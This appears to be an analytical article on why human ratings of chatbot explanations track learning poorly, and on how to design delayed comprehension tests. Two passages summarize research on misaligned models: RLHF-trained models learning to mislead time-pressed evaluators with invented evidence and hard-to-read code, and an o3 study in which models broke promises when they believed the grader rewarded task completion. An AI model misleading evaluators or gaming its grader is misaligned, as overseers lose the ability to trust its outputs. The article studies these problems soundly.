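| Correlation r | 1 + b·r | Change in learning per standard deviation of rating | Pairs in which the higher-rated response teaches more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.76 | 77% |
| 0 | 1.0 | +0.45 | 65% |
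| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | 46% |

Suppose a developer generates 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest rating, which would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With r at 0, that response would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average for learning. Choosing by learning directly would give 2.5, so selecting by rating still improves learning, but more slowly. With r at −0.6, the chosen response would be about 0.3 standard deviations worse than average for learning but 2.2 better in appearance. This would look to users like a large improvement. Simulations of AI advice have shown a similar pattern, with satisfaction rising while usefulness fell.

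The strong claim is that raters tend to prefer the less informative response, which in this model means that 1 + b·r is negative. The weak claim is that ratings barely track learning, which means that their correlation is close to zero. This could happen if b·r is close to −1, or if appearance is unrelated to learning but has a very large weight. For example, with b = 10 and r = 0, the higher-rated response would teach more in only 53% of pairs.

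A small reversal would also be hard to detect. Even with a perfect measure of learning, a study would need about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing an agreement rate of 46% from 50%. The studies of mnemonics and plans had far fewer pairs and rougher measures.

The sign of r depends on the feature. In the Moon example, r would probably be near zero for larger type, positive for headings that help readers find their way, and negative for deleting the exercise. A developer would need to estimate r separately for each change that training is likely to make.

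### Goodhart's law

The correlation between length and informativeness can also change during training. Early on, many answers may be too short, so longer ones tend to explain more. Once answers include the useful details, the only way to make them longer is to pad them. A developer who measured the correlation at the start would have good reason to think that rewarding length was safe, but this would no longer be true later in training.

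This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In his own version, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) quotes this and applies it to Arena. The paper describes companies privately testing models there and publishing selected scores, and argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some of them overfit to the leaderboard, which means tuning a model to that particular test. A model could then climb the ranking without improving as much for people elsewhere.

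The same pressure applies to style adjustments. If a leaderboard stops rewarding length, a developer who selects models by rank will tend to keep those that score well because of some other cue, such as a cheerful tone, even if nobody has identified that cue.

### What changes after training on preferences

Lambert gives a before-and-after example from Tülu 3, a family of openly released models. Before preference training, one of these models answered a question about RLHF in four paragraphs of prose. After training with a version of DPO designed to limit length, it gave a longer answer to the same question, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar. He attributes the general trend towards longer answers to the preferences of average raters, because a longer answer can seem more thorough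 or trustworthy when someone judges it quickly.

A single pair of answers can't show how much a reader would learn from either one, but developers have seen human preferences diverge from other measures of quality. Lambert quotes Alibaba's Qwen team as reporting that DPO improved its results in human evaluations but lowered its benchmark scores.

Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, with models including Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without the same kind of reinforcement learning. At the same quality score, Llama 2's responses sounded more assertive. This fits the idea that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but the models also differed in size and in the rest of their training. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and suggest repeating the comparison with equivalent starting models.

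### Did RLHF teach models to mislead evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF by having people judge their responses. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how often people were wrong to approve a response, as well as how often they approved one.

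They used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on earlier judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
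|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Lower effort doesn't explain the evaluators' additional mistakes, since they used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

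After training, the model's false arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and these programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Training for approval can therefore make responses harder to follow, and an obscure response is sometimes safer from criticism.

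Other researchers later inspected the code and argued that the reading experiment did not represent ordinary RLHF. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage. A language model estimated that this was too little to answer the question in about 87% of cases. The critics concluded that the model in training had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward only by sounding convincing.

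The researchers reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave the full passage to both the model in training and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from about 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again withheld most of the passage from the model in training and all of it from the reward model, accuracy no longer improved much, but it did not fall. The original result may therefore depend on the particular model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

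This reanalysis is also limited, because the critics reran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that the programming experiment had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test whether this mattered. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much this experiment shows about normal training.

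The original team replied that they had made the reward flawed on purpose, so that the reward model would imitate evaluators who have too little time to check a long text. They added that much training software shortens texts in this way, and that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception.

The critics' objection is convincing if the question is how often a well-built system learns to mislead people about facts it has been given. Withholding the passage removes q from the reward and leaves only appearance, so there is no reason to expect correctness to improve. But for explanations, a developer can't supply the missing information by showing the reward model more text, because neither the question nor the response shows what a reader will be able to do later. The experiment may be a better guide to explanations than to the reading task it was meant to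 represent, although it measured whether people recognized correct answers, not what they learned.

### Models that respond to what the grader wants

A model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than favoring lists or confident language. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training.

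Researchers trained two copies each of an earlier and a late version of o3 on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. In the late version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader affected the model's behavior much more later in training.

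The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the experiment doesn't show that models learn to please human raters in the same way. The trend also varied between tasks. But if a model trained on ratings did learn to look for whatever its raters reward, it could still find other cues after ratings were corrected for length, lists and tone. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model can be hard to detect in training, because it behaves like one with the intended aims whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

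## How to build a delayed comprehension test

To find out whether a response informs its readers, someone has to test them without it. Adjusting ratings for length, lists or tone isn't enough, though it may give a better estimate of what people like. In a delayed comprehension test, readers answer questions some time after reading, when they can no longer consult the response.

Suppose a developer wants to know which response better explains the phases of the Moon, the friendly A or the dry B. The test could run as follows:

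1. List what a reader should come to know: that the Sun always lights half of the Moon, that people on Earth see more or less of the lit half as the Moon orbits, that the Earth's shadow doesn't cause the phases, and how to work out where the Sun is from the Moon's shape.
2. Have someone who hasn't seen either response write the questions and the marking scheme from this list.
3. Randomly assign each reader to response A, response B, a text by an expert, or no text on the subject.
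4. Record how long each person reads, and ask for a rating straight afterwards.
5. Remove the response.
6. Test everyone a day or more later, and have people who don't know which text each reader saw mark the answers.

The test questions are written first, as they were in the Harvard physics experiment, because someone who has read response A will tend to ask about whatever A covers, perhaps in A's own words.

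Comparing readers of the expert text with people who read nothing shows whether the test works. If the readers do no better, either the text failed to teach or the questions can't detect learning, and a tie between A and B means little. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equal learning gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, but no group worked through practice problems without a tutor, so the study can't show how much either kind of tutoring added. The expert-text and no-text groups also provide a scale for A and B. If people with no text average 50%, readers of A 55%, readers of B 70% and readers of the expert text 75%, then A delivers a fifth of the expert text's benefit and B four fifths.

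Each reader sees only one response, since someone who read both would learn from both. The developer therefore also needs separate raters to compare A and B side by side in the usual way. Readers score their response before they see any test questions, because trying to answer the questions would show them how much they had learned.

The developer should also decide in advance which score and which delay will count. Four kinds of question and three delays give 12 possible comparisons. If the responses were equally good and the comparisons independent, at least one comparison would be statistically significant 46% of the time.

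### What to ask

| Kind of question | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Why does the Moon seem to change shape over a month? | Whether readers remember the explanation |
| Transfer | During a new moon, an astronaut on the side of the Moon facing Earth looks up. What shape does the Earth seem to be? | Whether readers can use the idea in a case neither response covered |
| False or omitted claim | Does the Earth's shadow cause a half moon? | Whether the response created a misconception or failed to correct one |
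| Control | How fast is the Moon moving away from the Earth? | Whether readers guess or look things up |

A reader can answer the recall question by repeating a remembered sentence. To answer the transfer question, they have to work out that the Sun lights the whole side of the Earth that faces the Moon, so the Earth looks full from there.

The form of the answer can also affect what a test detects. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), some calculus students wrote explanations of their reasoning during a 60-minute practice session. They completed 17 problems on average, against 59 in the control group, but improved by about the same amount. The groups didn't differ significantly on the ordinary test or in their answers to multiple-choice transfer questions. They differed only in their written explanations for one type of transfer question. If that difference is real, a multiple-choice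 test would have missed it. The result needs repeating, though, because a language model scored the explanations and this was one positive result among several null ones.

The marking scheme for questions about false claims has to be based on the facts, not the response. The question writer can't anticipate every error a response will make, so a fact-checker can add questions after reading both responses. Every group answers these questions, but the developer reports the results separately to keep the main test independent of the responses. The developer can then tell where a misconception came from by comparing each group with the one that read no text. If 40% of the no-text group blames the Earth's shadow, and 40% of A's readers do too, A failed to correct the mistake. If 60% of A's readers do, A spread it. An omission counts against a response only if the missing point was on the original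 list.

Control questions ask about facts that appear in none of the texts. In the quiz that Alavi and colleagues gave after 24 hours, the correct answer to two such questions was "I have not seen this information before." Suppose the control question about the Moon's speed offers that option, the true speed and three false speeds. If 6% of readers choose a false speed and 16% choose the true one, then probably 2% guessed each speed, including the true one. The other 14% who chose the true speed knew it or looked it up. Testing a few people under supervision would show how many knew it.

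Letting people look things up during a test can reverse its result. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) studied a mathematics platform where students answer word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they can't easily paste. The study followed results for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems, although the 95% interval runs from 2% to 44%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%. Someone who saw only the unsupervised results would have concluded that students were learning more.

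A developer who can't supervise readers can discourage cheating by using questions that are awkward to copy and paste and by paying everyone the same regardless of score. However, equal pay also removes a reason to try.

### Why the response has to be gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on what happens when help is removed. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

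| Experiment | Solved without help, after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

People with AI did worse than the other group once it was removed, but they had done better while using it, so a test that left the AI available would have ranked the groups in the opposite order. They also gave up on more problems after the AI was removed, and the difference was significant in the first and third experiments.

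Losing a tool partway through a task could be disruptive in itself, so in the second experiment people without AI also had a sidebar, with worked solutions to earlier problems, and lost it at the same point. Most AI users (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

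Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Their experiments are therefore evidence for removing the response, but not for waiting before the test.

### When waiting changed the result

The best-known evidence for delaying the test comes from memory research. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarizes experiments by Roediger and Karpicke in which people studied prose passages, then either studied them again or practiced recalling them. Recall practice led to better memory later, even when studying again had produced better scores at first. Similarly, readers of a response that repeats its main point might outscore readers of one that asks them to recall it, but only on an immediate test.

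In *WordCraft* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 48 Chinese university students learned eight English words. A third of them used WordCraft, an AI tool that guides learners through making a mnemonic and a picture for each word. The others used either an ordinary chat with GPT-4o or digital flashcards. The WordCraft group did slightly better than the flashcard group on the immediate test, but the difference between them was statistically significant only on the test a week later.

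That alone doesn't prove the gap grew, because the researchers compared the groups separately at each test. Both groups also did well at first on only eight words, which left little room for a difference to show until people began to forget. A second experiment with 20 students gives clearer evidence. Students immediately recalled 7.10 of 8 words when they had made the mnemonics themselves and 6.45 when other students had made them. After a week they recalled 6.25 and 4.20, so the gap had roughly tripled. However, everyone studied their own mnemonics first, which may have contributed.

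Study time is a bigger problem for the comparison with flashcards. Students could stop when they felt they had mastered the words, and they spent an average of 46 minutes with WordCraft and 27 with flashcards. The extra time could explain WordCraft's later advantage. Flashcards may also have made students feel finished too soon, in which case the shorter study time was part of the method's effect.

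Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, found a complete reversal. They trained medical students in chest compressions on a manikin that adjusted its own resistance, while a headset displayed feedback on its chest. One group had full support in all three rounds of training, while another had support that faded from round to round. Both groups then did compressions without support, right after training and again 30 days later.

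| Test | Accuracy of depth, full support | Accuracy of depth, fading support | Accuracy of rate, full support | Accuracy of rate, fading support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after training | 81.8% | 78.5% | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| 30 days later | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 79.7% |

The researchers report statistically significant advantages for full support on the first test and for fading support on the second. However, the differences are small, each group had only 12 people, and pressing on a chest is a physical skill. The experiment shows that a ranking can reverse within a month, but it can't show how often this would happen with written explanations.

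Groups that perform similarly right after training can also differ later. *Replay, Revise, and Refresh* (2026) reports on three groups of community health workers in India who took refresher training. Right after training, the second and third groups did not differ significantly from each other, and both differed from the first. By the long-term test, the third group differed from both of the others, and the second no longer differed significantly from the first.

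### When waiting made no difference

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students three programming tasks to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students then answered ten questions about the tasks without looking at their code. The 55 students in the analysis answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

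| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Questions immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Questions after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Taking away the help reversed the ranking, but waiting two days hardly changed the gap. But taking the first test may have helped students remember the answers, so they might have forgotten more over the two days if they hadn't taken it.

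In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025), students who read a textbook averaged 68% on an immediate test and 67% on another test three to seven days later. The first test had 12 questions and the second had 6, and if the second was easier, it could have hidden some forgetting. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people learned how a robot makes decisions. Those who studied mistakes or explained their reasoning improved slightly between the immediate and delayed tests, while the control group got slightly worse. The groups' changes did not differ significantly.

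A delay changes the comparison between two responses only if their readers forget at different rates. If readers of A and B both lose ten points overnight, an immediate test shows the same difference for less money. A delay is most likely to matter when, as with the two Moon responses, only one makes readers do something that slows forgetting, such as recalling a fact or working out a step.

### How long to wait

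Alavi and colleagues waited 24 hours because research suggests that a night's sleep helps separate lasting knowledge from what people still have in mind. Any longer delay should depend on when readers will need the knowledge. Thirty days made sense for resuscitation, which people may have to perform long after a course. For a general explanation from a chatbot, a day is a reasonable minimum, and a developer can retest some readers later to see whether the ranking holds.

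*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a preregistered trial of this kind. Researchers assigned 131 students preparing for a bar exam to one of three AI tools, tested them all immediately, and retested 18 randomly chosen students from each group after about four weeks. Retesting only a subset saves money but can detect only large effects. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest difference that two groups of 18 can reliably reveal is about 19 points.

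Over longer delays, what people do before the test matters more. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, gave 89 students the same lesson on statistics and then varied how they practiced over seven weeks. Students who practiced recalling the material, with questions that adapted to their answers, averaged 78% at the end, while those who asked an AI whatever they liked averaged 67%. In a test of explanations, such differences in practice would make the scores noisier, though random assignment would keep them from systematically favoring A or B.

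### Prior knowledge and reading time

Random assignment also balances prior knowledge on average. Testing readers beforehand makes the comparison more precise, but it can change how they read. Akgun and Toker cite evidence that people learn more from a lesson after attempting questions about it, even when their answers are wrong. A reader who has just failed a question about the half moon will look for the answer in the response, which an ordinary reader might not do. A developer can avoid this by asking different questions beforehand, or by having readers rate their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5, as *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) did.

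The value of a pretest depends on how well it predicts the final score. If the correlation between them is r, adjusting for the pretest multiplies the number of readers needed by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.5 therefore cuts the number of readers by a quarter. In Akgun and Toker's study, though, scores at the start barely predicted the results seven weeks later.

Reading time can greatly affect how much people remember. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who worked on documents without AI recalled 42% more when they had sufficient time than when they didn't. A developer can fairly compare responses either by giving everyone the same reading time, which tests how much a response teaches per minute, or by letting people read for as long as they like, which tests how much it teaches in ordinary use.

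If reading time varies, the main result should not be statistically adjusted for it, because reading time is partly an effect of the response. If response B teaches more because its exercise keeps people thinking for another three minutes, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the developer wanted to measure. Reporting scores and reading times side by side lets users decide whether the extra learning is worth the time.

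### Readers who don't come back

Random assignment produces comparable groups, but they stay comparable only if similar people remain in each. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People who struggled with fractions could reach 3 with the AI's answers but not on their own. This rule and an attention check removed 3% of the group with AI and 26% of the group without it, so the people left in the group without AI were better at fractions. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest that everyone took without AI. They excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other, and the gap in final scores shrank from 17 points to 6.

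People who skip the delayed test cause the same problem. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor for British school science in which 929 students took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its students, and the group with the tutor lost 27.7%.

A difference of that size could matter in a test of explanations. Suppose 72.3% of B's readers return but only 66.8% of A's, and B's returning readers score 5 points higher on average. If everyone who returns after reading A would also have returned after reading B, then about 7.6% of B's returning readers would have dropped out had they read A. Removing them would lower B's average by about 3 points if they were its best scorers, or raise it by about 3 if they were its worst, assuming scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. B's true advantage among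 readers who would return either way could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, even before allowing for chance.

Large losses of participants are avoidable. Dong and colleagues booked the sessions in advance and enrolled only people who could return after 30 days, and all 60 came back. *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* emailed students a second test after three days, and 58 of 60 completed it. However, people who commit to a second session may be more conscientious than typical users.

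### Tests that teach

Recalling something strengthens the memory of it, so an immediate test can change the result of a later one. The simplest solution is to test each reader only once. A developer who wants results for two delays can randomly assign each reader to one of them, although this doubles the number of readers needed.

Another option is to ask different questions each time. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), people took a test on ten words after three days and on ten others after seven. This works well for separate words but less well for an explanation, since a question about the half moon may remind readers of the idea they need for a later question about the full moon. The two tests also have to be equally hard. Akgun and Toker dealt with this by writing two versions and varying which one students took first.

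### How many readers

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of declaring a difference when there is none at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 5, the last term is 16 and the formula gives about 250 readers per group. If 20% drop out, the developer has to recruit about 315 per group, or 1,260 for all four.

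The number depends heavily on the size of the difference and on how noisy the test is:

| Difference to detect | Readers per group, standard deviation 20 | Readers per group, standard deviation 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 28 | 81 |
| 5 points | about 250 | about 725 |
| 2.5 points | about 1,000 | about 2,900 |

A longer test usually gives a steadier score for each reader, so adding questions may be cheaper than adding readers. The standard deviation was about 34 points in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, which measured performance with only three problems, and 15 to 19 points in Bergh and colleagues' study, which used ten questions.

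Finding out which response people prefer is much easier. If 60% of raters prefer A, then detecting that this isn't an even split takes about 194 choices in all:

choices = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 194

At $15 an hour, the rate Liu and colleagues paid, and three minutes per choice, collecting the raters' choices would cost about $146. A delayed comprehension test of A against B, with 315 readers each and 25 minutes per reader for the two sessions, would cost about $3,900. The times are guesses, but the test would plausibly cost more than 25 times as much, and the result would arrive at least a day later.

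That is enough for one comparison on one topic. To decide which of two models explains things better overall, a developer needs many topics, because a model that is better at explaining the Moon may be worse at explaining inflation. Suppose the true difference between the models averages 5 points but varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 10. The developer would then need about 32 topics even if the measurement on each were perfect. With 50 topics, 14 readers per model on each would be enough, or 1,400 readings in total. One person can read about several topics, which reduces the number of people needed, and the statistical model from the plans study can help separate readers' skill from the difficulty of the questions.

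### How rare such tests are

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) classified 88 studies of language-model tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each study could support.

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies at this level | Studies at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality of a response or one part of the system | 12 | 88 |
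| 2 | Quality of the teaching | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Later behavior or success in the task or conversation | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Learning measured in real people | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 88 studies measured human learning, and only one of those measured transfer or delayed retention. The levels rank studies by what they can establish, not by how well the researchers carried them out, so a careful study of teaching quality may be better work than a sloppy learning experiment.

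Adak and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as failure rates, since many of the studies had other aims, such as building a simulated student. Of the 34 studies that reported a later result for the learner or the task, 10 measured learning. They also counted doubtful cases as absent and covered only conversational tutoring through the end of August 2026. The resuscitation study falls outside that scope, and *AI Cosmos* appeared later. Even so, few people who evaluate AI tutors check what learners remember.

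*StudentBench* gives two practical reasons for testing only immediate gains. Keeping track of a large sample costs money, and AI improves so quickly that a model may be out of date before the results appear. The second reason matters less for a delay of one day than for one of several months. If the aim is to learn which features of an explanation help people, the findings may also still be useful after the model is out of date.

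### Objections to testing readers

Many people who ask a chatbot for something, such as a working program, only want the job done. For resuscitation, Dong and colleagues recommend gradually withdrawing support only in training, and giving continuous support to someone trying to save a life. A developer should therefore use comprehension tests for requests to explain or teach, and judge other responses by whether they get the job done. The developer can't always tell these requests apart, since a student's homework question can look just like a request for a quick answer.

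Tests also favor whatever is easy to test. Adak and colleagues point out that research on AI tutors concentrates on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where correct answers are relatively easy to define. A good explanation of the causes of a war might change how someone reads the news for years, and ten questions the next day would probably miss that. Developers who selected models by test scores could also end up with responses that drill readers in names and definitions. New questions for every round, more transfer questions and written answers would make that less likely, but they would all add to the cost. These problems are a good reason not to rely on test scores alone, but a weaker reason to prefer ratings, which don't measure long-term effects either.

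The most serious problem is that errors do more harm in a memorable response. Suppose a response about a medicine gives nine correct facts and one wrong dose. Readers who remember all of it will score 90% on a test with one question per fact. Readers of a less memorable response with the right dose could easily score lower. Developers should report false beliefs separately from the total score and decide before the test how many are acceptable.

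Even then, a test of ordinary size will miss some dangerous mistakes. Suppose a response raises the share of readers who believe the wrong dose from 5% to 12%. A test with 250 readers per group has about an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the share rises only to 8%, the chance is less than 30%, so someone still has to check the facts in the response before readers see it.

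## Changing what raters do before they judge

A delayed comprehension test could cost 25 times as much as collecting raters' choices, so developers have good reason to keep using ratings and try to improve them. They could ask raters to wait before judging, have them use the response first, show them the results of using it, give them better instructions, or hire expert raters.

### Waiting before judging

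In a 1991 experiment on judgments of learning, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky had people study word pairs and predict how well they would recall them. People made some predictions immediately and others after a short delay, for example after seeing ten more items. *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later* reports a correlation between predictions and recall of 0.38 for immediate predictions and 0.90 for delayed ones.

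The usual measure in this research is called gamma, and it shows how well someone puts items in order. Take any two items that a person rated differently and of which they later recalled only one. The order is right if the recalled item had the higher rating. Over all such comparisons,

gamma = (number in the right order − number in the wrong order) / total number

A gamma of 0.90 means that 95% of the comparisons are in the right order, and 0.38 means that 69% are. Guessing would give 50%.

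Choosing between two responses requires what psychologists call resolution, the ability to judge which items are better than others. Calibration is how close predictions come to actual scores. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* gives the example of a student who expects to remember 70% of the material and remembers 80%. The student's calibration is off because they are underconfident, but their resolution may still be good if they know which topics they have learned best.

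Later experiments confirmed the advantage of waiting. The meta-analysis that put the accuracy of immediate judgments at 0.42 put that of delayed judgments at 0.75, according to Fraundorf and colleagues, or 0.77, according to *Study techniques differentially influence the delayed judgment-of-learning accuracy of adolescent children* (Hughes, Taylor and Thomas, 2018). The delays were usually between one and ten minutes, and accuracy improved whatever their length.

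The answer also has to be out of view when the rater judges. Waiting makes little or no difference with word pairs if people see both words when they judge. A rater who reopened a response the next day would have the same problem, because each step would look familiar again. The rater should see only the original question, such as why the Moon goes through phases, and judge how well they could answer it now.

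Each rater should read only one response, as in a comprehension test, and the developer should compare the two groups' average ratings. This takes more raters than asking each rater to choose between the two responses.

### Why waiting helps

Nelson and Dunlosky thought that immediate judgments are less accurate because they draw on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Seconds after someone studies a word pair, it is still in working memory, so it feels easy to remember. A few minutes later it has gone, and the person can recall it only from long-term memory, which the test also depends on. The results in *Enhanced metamemory at delays* (1997) fit this explanation. Distracting people for 2.5 to 30 seconds after they studied a pair made their predictions more accurate, and waiting four or five minutes helped more.

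Other psychologists objected that a delayed judgment changes the memory it is supposed to measure. To predict whether they will recall a word, people try to recall it. If they succeed, they give a high rating, and having recalled the word makes it easier to recall on the test. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2016) argues that this could account for the whole advantage of waiting. People also use the scale differently after a delay. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* notes that immediate ratings tend to fall in the middle of the scale, while more than half of delayed ratings are at the ends, and asks whether this shift creates the apparent improvement.

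Either of the first two explanations would suit a developer, because in both cases the rating depends on what the rater can recall. But if judging strengthens memory, delayed raters will remember more than ordinary readers, so the developer should not also use them in a later comprehension test.

### Explanations are harder to judge than word pairs

The evidence for waiting is much weaker when people read texts. Maki (1998), in *Predicting performance on text*, had 96 students read six short texts and predict how well they would answer multiple-choice questions on them. Some predicted right after each text and others after reading all six. When the test came later, delayed predictions were no more accurate than immediate ones, and neither kind was reliably better than chance. Predictions were most accurate when students both predicted and took the test right after reading.

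Maki suggests that the students who waited may have had too little information to base their ratings on. They saw only each text's title and a one-sentence description, which may not have brought to mind the facts needed to answer the questions. Even a short text also contains far more than anyone can recall just before giving a rating. The type of material matters even with words, since Kelemen (2000), in *Metamemory Cues and Monitoring Accuracy*, found no advantage for delayed predictions in an experiment with lists of words grouped by category.

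Raters may also not try very hard to remember. In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) had 210 people study five passages. Judging their learning after a delay, with the text out of view, did not improve people's comprehension a week later, even when the researchers had told them to recall the passages silently. A serious attempt at recall would probably have helped. *The effect of delayed judgments of learning on retention* (2021) discusses a similar possibility for word pairs, that people sometimes give a rating without finishing searching their memory.

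Waiting doesn't remove the influence of style either. Luna, Martín-Luengo and Albuquerque (2018), in *Do delayed judgements of learning reduce metamemory illusions?*, combined 28 experiments in which people studied words in large or small type. A delay reduced but did not eliminate the effect of type size on people's predictions of how well they would remember the words.

### Using the response first

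Asking readers to write something down is one way to make sure they try to recall a text. In experiments described by *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education*, students read texts of about 1,000 words and then wrote five keywords that captured the essence of each. The correlation between their judgments of their own comprehension and their test scores was 0.71, compared with 0.25 for students who wrote no keywords. As gamma values, these correlations mean that students put 86% of comparisons in the right order with keywords and 63% without. The lower correlation is typical of people judging their own comprehension, since *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* puts the usual average at 0.25 to 0.27.

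*Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* specifies that students have to write the keywords long enough after reading, but before they judge. It also reports a smaller benefit for sixth-graders, whose accuracy rose from zero or below to about 0.40. Pooled results for keywords, summaries and similar tasks show a moderate improvement, so a developer shouldn't expect to reach 0.71.

Answering questions first may work even better. In Maki's experiment, students also estimated how well they had done on each text after answering the questions about it. These estimates were better than chance in every group, including the groups whose predictions were not. Hughes and colleagues found that children and adults who had taken a practice test on word pairs made more accurate delayed judgments than those who had studied the pairs again. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who only studied again,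 gamma was 0.16 even after a five-minute delay.

Another option is to have raters explain the response back or apply it to a new case. In the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues reported a similar drop for explanations of AI systems. People without technical training looked at explanations of how much each factor had contributed to a model's individual predictions, and their sense of understanding the model fell once the researchers examined that understanding. These explanations had little in common with a chatbot's prose, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

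In the first experiment of a more recent study by Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, trainee primary school teachers watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video that explained energy through four properties, such as its conservation. Half of them then spent up to 30 minutes applying these properties to new examples, including a car driving uphill. Their average rating of their belief that they had understood fell from 3.60 out of 5 before the task to 3.30 afterwards. The group without a task had rated theirs at 3.59.

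The task did not improve their knowledge. They scored 49% on a test of the concept, compared with 50% for the group that only watched the video. Since both scores were low, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer consider the lower belief more realistic.

Their second experiment had one group recall the video's content and another apply it to new cases. Recalling it lowered people's belief that they understood it from 3.70 to 3.53, and applying it lowered that belief from 3.57 to 3.21. Only the group that applied the content ended significantly below the group without a task. There was again no sign of extra learning. Average scores rose by about 16 points in both task groups and by 20 in the group without a task, which had started with less knowledge.

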